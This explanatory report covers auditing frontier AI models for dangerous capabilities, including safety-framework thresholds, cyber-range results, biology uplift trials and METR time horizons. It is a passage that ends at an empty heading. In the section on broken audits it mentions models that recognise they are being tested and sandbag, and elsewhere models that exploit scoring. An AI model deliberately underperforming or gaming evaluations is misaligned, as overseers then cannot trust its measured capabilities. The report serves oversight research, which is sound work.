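# Auditing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the incentives to act on what audits find

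## What is a dangerous-capability audit, and what should follow from it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence. Such models write software, analyze scientific data and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the same skills could help a person break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable such severe harm. The ability to automate AI research also counts, because it could lead to stronger models faster than anyone can check them.

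Companies that build frontier models have promised, in published policies called safety frameworks, to watch for these abilities and respond when they appear. A framework contains capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as levels at which specific abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". Mitigations, or safeguards, are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as refusing dangerous requests, limiting who may use the model or protecting it from theft. In a dangerous-capability audit, an independent auditor uses non-public information to check whether the developer measured the capability properly, interpreted the result fairly and did what its framework requires.

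The practice is only a few years old. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with first proposing "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19, 2023, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026), and OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind published its first version on May 17, 2024, according to the list of versions in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Days later, at an international AI summit in Seoul, developers from several countries jointly pledged to publish such frameworks and to state at what level a risk would become intolerable. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) cited its framework in describing how it was keeping that pledge. METR has since counted twelve developers with published frameworks, including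 Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea.

All of these policies depend on the same steps. For a model that may help with cyberattacks, the developer first decides how much help would be too much. Evaluators then measure what the model can do, and the developer compares the result with that threshold. If the model has crossed it, the developer adds safeguards, restricts the release or stops work. An outsider checks that each step happened as claimed, and someone with power over the developer, perhaps a regulator, a court or a large customer, can penalize a failure.

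### Setting the threshold

A developer starts from a threat model, a concrete account of who could do what harm with the AI model and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be new compared with what existing tools allow and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Cyber capability qualifies, and OpenAI gives it two levels, High and Critical.

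The table lists these alongside Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2 in its shorthand) from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and two of the "Critical Capability Levels" from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Framework | Threshold | Decisive words | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High (cyber) | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Safeguards against misuse before release; security controls during development |
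| OpenAI | Critical (cyber) | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention | Safeguards during development too; until OpenAI has specified them, "halt further development" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | CB-1 (known weapons) | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Existing protections, known as ASL-3, or stronger ones |
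| Anthropic | CB-2 (novel weapons) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Cyber uplift level 1 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Internal approval of a safety case before outside release; stronger security for the model |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) uplift level 1 | the same harm, through help to "low to medium resourced actors" | The same |

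A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. ASL-3 combines filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of users who need an exemption, continual attempts to defeat the company's own defenses, and protection against theft. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These thresholds measure different kinds of things. OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, so an evaluator can at least imagine a test for them. Google DeepMind's level depends on uplift, meaning how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than with the other resources they have, and on the damage that would result. To apply it, the company has to estimate who would attack, how well the targets would defend themselves and what the attack would cost. Two models with identical scores on hacking exercises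 could fall on different sides of the threshold if defenders improved between the two assessments.

The thresholds for AI research also differ in numbers. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is that AI delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if the rate of progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase. On speed alone, Anthropic's threshold would be met well before OpenAI's Critical level, but both companies also have an alternative test based on what the AI can do as a researcher, which makes the thresholds harder to compare.

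Developers even use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice weapon-maker with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests, for novel weapons, a world with only the best models of 2023. Because all three baselines stay fixed, small increases in danger from one model to the next add up and will eventually cross a threshold. A developer therefore cannot approve a model just because it is only slightly more dangerous than last year's.

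The thresholds themselves change. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the May 2026 version redefined the novel-weapons threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described its 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it wanted something broader, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An auditor therefore has to establish which version applied on the day of the decision.

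### From a test result to a safeguard

Evaluators might test the cyber model by having it attack practice networks. This can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one, because better prompts, better tools or more computing time might have improved the result. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later do with the model.

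A score alone does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a practice network is only a stand-in for the hardened systems that the threshold is about. OpenAI fixes certain scores in advance as signs that a model may have crossed. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, then weighs the scores together with other evidence and can ask for deeper study. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, designed to give warning before a model reaches the real one. If the company judges that the model is still far from danger and the risk is acceptable, it may respond to an alert by resetting the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the first setting was too cautious, but an auditor needs to see the reasons for the change as well as the new number.

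The comparison may be inconclusive. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to receive that designation. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in February with its threshold for AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. A framework written only for clear results would leave a developer free to carry on while the result is uncertain. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring extra safeguards for models that the company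 forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that have.

What happens after a model crosses a capability threshold depends on the details of each company's policy. OpenAI's instruction to halt at the Critical level lasts only until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. If a model crosses the cyber threshold, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for release outside the company. It may use the model internally and continue developing it without them, though its framework still calls for adequate security around the model. Anthropic's policy separates measures it plans to take whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

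The other two companies also take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do. Such clauses have a sound reason behind them, since withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. But they make one developer's safeguards depend on the conduct of the least careful one, and outsiders cannot judge whether a developer has used them fairly without also examining the rival's model.

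### Who does the checking

People use the word "audit" loosely for several activities that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization that runs it. A verification determines whether a specific claim is true. An assessment may involve either or both. An audit is a qualified party's systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

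Letting the cyber model attack a practice network and recording how far it gets is an evaluation. Confirming that the company tested the same version it later released, or that its filter blocks the stated share of attack requests, is a verification. An auditor would need both, and would examine the test logs, the report to the company's decision-makers, the security around the model and the reasons for the release, then judge all of this evidence against the framework. The auditor would also state how much confidence the evidence supports, which Brundage and colleagues grade in four assurance levels.

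By that standard there has been little auditing so far. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that the best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four levels. Their paper is partly advocacy, and several of its authors work for organizations that could expect to do the auditing. Its distinctions are still useful, because a company can truthfully announce that outsiders "tested" its model when nobody outside has checked what it did with the results.

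It also matters who the auditor answers to. The developer's own staff can see everything, including versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests, but they work under pressure to meet a launch date and may share their colleagues' blind spots. An outsider whom the developer hires or invites is more independent, but the developer can still influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the outsider publishes. A government body does not depend on the developer's fees, and it can use classified information. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

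The main outside evaluators are these:

- METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own.
- Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or work against the people overseeing them.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests how far models can help with work on dangerous viruses.
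- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models and their safeguards, often before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, does similar work for the American government.

Some evidence suggests that outside checks improve safety. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by the two government bodies before release found problems that developers then fixed. Those are the easier cases, since a developer that fixes a problem can still launch. A problem that can't be fixed quickly puts the launch at risk, and the frameworks give outsiders little power in such cases. OpenAI offers outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic goes further on paper, with a plan for at least one "candid and disinterested" external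 reviewer of its risk reports once its models reach the AI-research threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewer.

None of this gives an outsider the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind also leaves approval to an internal body. Any penalty that a company does not impose on itself has to come from the law, insurers, customers or investors.

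### Two ways the chain breaks

The measurement may be wrong. Suppose the cyber model can run an attack from beginning to end, but the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time. Or suppose the model recognized that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately did badly (sandbagging). In either case, the score falls below the threshold and triggers no safeguard. Everyone afterwards can act in good faith, and an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its procedure will find that it did. The company has a strong commercial reason to look for errors that overstate a model's abilities, because they delay harmless products, but no comparable commercial reason to look for abilities the test missed.

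An audit can also fail because nobody acts on a correct measurement. The evaluators may report that the model can run the attack, and the developer may reply that the evidence is ambiguous, that a rival's model can do the same, or that its existing filters are enough. An outside evaluator who disagrees may have signed a contract that forbids saying so. More accurate tests would not change the outcome, because the developer already has the correct answer. It will act if it expects to lose more by ignoring the finding than by delaying the launch.

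## How do evaluators measure whether a model has reached a threshold?

A capability threshold describes a real-world event, such as a novice producing a weapon or a model breaking into a hardened network on its own. Evaluators cannot let such an event happen as a test, so they measure something related but safe. They then have to infer from the result whether the model has reached the threshold, and this inference is usually harder to get right than the measurement.

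### From a threat model to a judgment

Evaluators first break the threat model into the abilities an attacker needs, then look for the ones most people lack today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide to practice among the Forum's member developers, calls this a "bottleneck assessment". For biological weapons, experts name the abilities a weapon-maker must have, and the tests should measure those.

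Evaluators then choose tasks to stand in for the harm. A task has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, which is easy to get wrong. For example, questions about dangerous microbes may only test general microbiology. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find hidden text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that success may reflect skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking. Tests also need the right difficulty, because models can pass an easy test long before they are dangerous and still fail a hard one after they have become dangerous.

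The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, see the results and carry on. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the larger test set. Keeping the two sets apart stops them from tuning the setup to the tasks that count. Evaluators also have to get past refusals, since a model that declines to help may still know how. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it, and AISI asked again.

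Elicitation also depends on computing time, which evaluators budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than the usual defaults. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that people already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show their limit. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators replace the single score with a curve of performance against computing time,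 because the upper end is relevant to well-funded attackers and the lower end to everyone else.

A model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. METR does six runs per task. McFadyen and colleagues did five, and counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded at least twice, to exclude lucky successes. This rule is sensible for comparing models but less suitable for judging danger, because an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success.

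Scoring is simple when a computer can check the answer, for instance by confirming that the model found the hidden text. For open-ended answers, evaluators write a rubric and have experts or another model apply it. Scoring rules can change the result considerably. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in a run and gave credit if any of them was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of their benchmarks. They also tested the effect of telling the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, allowing repeated answers raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the threat. An intruder usually finds out at once whether a stolen password works, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not learn for days that a step went wrong.

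Evaluators also need to know how a model succeeded. At METR, software and staff flag runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

Evaluators need a human baseline to interpret a model's score. When they test what a model can do alone, the baseline is usually how long a skilled person takes to do the same task. METR pays professionals who average about five years of experience to attempt most of its tasks with the same instructions the models get. When evaluators test uplift, meaning how much a model helps people, the baseline is how well people do without the model.

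Finally, somebody has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, which means judging how much harder the real attack would be than the test and how much a determined user could improve on the evaluators' elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders focus on repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold, where a small error would change the decision.

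### Why ruling out an ability takes more evidence

A model may fail a test because of weak elicitation or bad luck rather than a lack of ability. A developer who claims that a model cannot do something dangerous is claiming that no user will ever get it to do so, even with the better tools available next year.

Bad luck is the easiest of these explanations to put a number on. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

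p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 10 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails all of 100 runs, that upper bound falls to about 3%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 10 runs about 60% of the time, and the evaluators might then report that it could not do the task. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts with that model, undetected, would be more than 99% likely to succeed at least once.

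Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a single long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 300 would cost about $25,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. But because all 300 runs would use the same network and scaffold, they would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance, and not other uncertainty, such as how the model would perform on a different network or with a different scaffold.

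Evaluators can test a model on an easier version of a step that an attack requires, rather than on the attack itself. If they try hard to get the model to do the easier step and it still fails by a wide margin, they can conclude that it could not carry out the attack. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024, for use in safety cases about cyberattacks.

Each premise can be wrong. The model might find a route that avoids the step, or the test might be harder than reality in a way the evaluators overlooked. Still, the argument was a reasonable way to clear the models of a few years ago, which failed easy tasks badly. Passing the easier test does not show that a model is dangerous, but evaluators can no longer use this argument to rule the danger out. They then need tasks much closer to the harm, which are slower to build and riskier to run. Anthropic was in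 roughly this position when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against its AI-research threshold.

### Knowledge tests and expert probing

The cheapest way to test for a dangerous ability is to ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains expert-written questions, some of which have several correct options. An evaluator can require the exact set of correct options or give partial credit based on how many options the model would have to add or remove. Requiring the exact set gives no credit for nearly correct answers, so a model that often comes close can still score poorly, and a threshold set under one scoring rule can't be used with the other.

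Question sets are mainly useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities early. If a model does not know which materials a procedure requires, it is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through it. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models now outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. A high score does not show that the model could help someone do the work, because experts phrase the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

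In expert probing, a specialist questions the model at length and follows up on its answers. A virologist can ask about where real projects tend to fail and judge whether the advice would have saved a beginner a month of work. This can uncover useful help that a prepared list of questions would miss, or show that a model repeats textbook material but gives bad advice when an experiment goes wrong. However, two specialists may disagree, and neither can easily repeat the conversation with next year's model. Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing the grading criteria beforehand and hiding from the graders which model produced which answer.

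### A simulated attack on a company

A cyberattack requires many skills in the right order, and capture-the-flag exercises test them one at a time. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, and the score is the number of steps completed.

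No model finished the range until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

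The table adds the range of true success rates that is compatible with each result at 95% confidence (exact binomial intervals).

| Model | Source | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first figure | Digital Watch | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
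| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These intervals are very wide. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had been equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 would have appeared by chance about 37% of the time. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. No model had completed it before, and the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who had tested only the first checkpoint would have missed this, even though no new model had been released in between.

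A long chain of steps also magnifies small gains in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs, and one that got each step right 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. This is only a rough picture, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry. But it suggests why a model can go from never finishing to finishing often without a dramatic change in any single skill, and why evaluators should look at the average number of steps completed as well as at complete runs.

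From the April result, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network. AISI drew no stronger conclusion because the range had no defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Even if a model finished The Last Ones every time, evaluators therefore could not tell from that result whether it had reached OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns hardened systems.

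The results also depend on how long the model is allowed to work. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's average had levelled off within that budget, a little short of the full 32 steps. In May, AISI still expected larger budgets to help. Both could be right if some further gain depends on a better scaffold, but an auditor could not be sure whether more computing time would close the gap.

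In July, AISI published results for two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far on the range as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treated these results as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has few ranges and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it had lost track of a long plan.

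Other evaluators have moved to more realistic targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security company ran with OpenAI, using a suite built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%). With 226 challenges instead of ten runs, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The suite also measures more varied work than a single network can.

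### Trials with human novices

Some thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help. Evaluators can measure this directly with a randomized trial, in which one group attempts a set of tasks with the model and another attempts the same tasks without it. Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial so far in a physical biology laboratory, from June to August 2025.

Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were told only the goal of each task and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The people assessing the samples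 did not know which group each sample came from.

The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The group gained access to GPT-5 in August.

Hong and colleagues' main preregistered measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

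The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A null result from such a trial is therefore weak evidence against moderate uplift.

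The other measures lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed a basic skills test, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. Using this model, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

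The results make a very large benefit unlikely for this population, with these models, in eight weeks, but they do not rule out a smaller one. They also do not apply directly to the models of late 2026 or to people with more training. The participants may not have got the most out of the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better than a student paid by the hour. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work, so real projects would have extra obstacles that a model might or might not help with.

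The comparison group's tools also have to match the threshold's baseline. In this trial, the group could use the internet of 2025 but not AI, which is close to the baselines that Google DeepMind and OpenAI use. If the baseline were an older, already capable AI model, a trial would have to give the comparison group that model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result for novices who answered biology questions and wrote code for biological problems on computers. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of being right. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well. The obvious explanation for the contrast with the laboratory trial is that typing a correct answer takes no manual skill. The quality of the models' answers may also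 have contributed. Hong and colleagues found that participants obtained workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Whichever explanation matters more, a developer relying on the computer study alone would estimate far more uplift than one relying on the laboratory trial.

Such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. A developer deciding whether to launch a model next month cannot wait for a new trial, so it will have to combine the last trial's results with faster tests of the current model.

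### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of a model's ability to work alone is METR's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. The human working time indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

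METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, it takes a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the times of the people who completed it, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. It then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

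Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 4 hours to 8.

For example, Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* lists the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's original set of tasks. METR put the model's 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope, β. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two base-2 logarithms is 3.42, so β is about 0.41. For an 8-hour task, t is 480 minutes, and the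 formula gives a success rate of about 43%.

With this slope, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by about a third. Because this decline is gentle, the model fails a fair number of short tasks and completes a fair number of long ones, so its 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. Which horizon matters depends on the threat. If an attacker can fail without consequence, even a 10% success rate may be dangerous. A company that wants to hand over its research to AI would need much higher reliability.

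The curve is unreliable far beyond the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, it implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50% success rate is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of roughly that length. It always completed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a dangerous task resembles those that a model always completes, the average understates the model's chance of completing it.

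METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

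In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. He found that the assumption holds fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

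The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted the people who had tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages. Including them lengthens the estimated times for hard tasks and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because the people it hires are new to each task and would be faster in a job they knew. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% under all the assumptions ErnestScribbler tried. The trend is therefore more certain than any one model's horizon, but a threshold decision depends on how capable a particular model is now.

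The tasks are also unlike much real research, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually check the result. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete, and that the gap is widening. His evidence is useful because it comes from actual work, but it does not measure the most that the models could do, because companies choose which tasks to give them.

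*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that METR published in November 2026, addressed some of these complaints. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models' progress on tasks with checkable answers continued to be exponential.

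The time horizon is better at showing that a model is below the AI-research thresholds than at showing that it has reached them. A model that fails most one-hour programming tasks is very unlikely to automate a research laboratory, so a short horizon was good evidence that a model was below the threshold. A horizon of 16 hours or more no longer provides that evidence, but it also does not establish that the model can choose a research question worth asking, which evaluators have to test separately.

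## How can a test miss a dangerous capability?

A test gives a false all-clear when it puts a model below a capability threshold the model has already reached. This can happen without any deception, for example when users get better performance from the model than the evaluators did.

### Weak elicitation

A test can miss a dangerous capability if it gives the model too few tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an example from July 2026. On AISI's suite of self-contained hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when it could use 50 million. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the horizon. The 14-hour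 figure is rough because, in May, the longest task in the suite took experts 12 hours. But even if the true figure were 10 hours, the smaller limit would have hidden most of what the models could do.

Newer models make better use of extra computing time than older ones, so a test with a budget that was adequate two years ago now misses more of what a model can do. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on its simulated networks by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

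Better software around the model, called a scaffold, can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues had the scaffold summarize the earlier part of a long attempt whenever it approached the limit of what the model could take in at once, so the model could keep working. Without such a tool, or with a strict limit on the number of steps, performance may level off early, and evaluators can mistake their setup's limit for the model's. Further training can also help. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model on a single correct example of a test task sometimes raised its score even when the model had not been holding anything back.

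The best remedy is to put as much effort into elicitation as a likely attacker would. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's framework commits to doing this through methods including fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), teams of models and added tools. The reviewers scored the commitment at only 75% because the developer had not explained what resources it expected attackers to have. AISI now tests models at several token budgets and checks whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. This gets expensive, because AISI has found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens raises it about as much as going from 5 to 10 million. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators should report it as a minimum.

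### Tests at their ceiling

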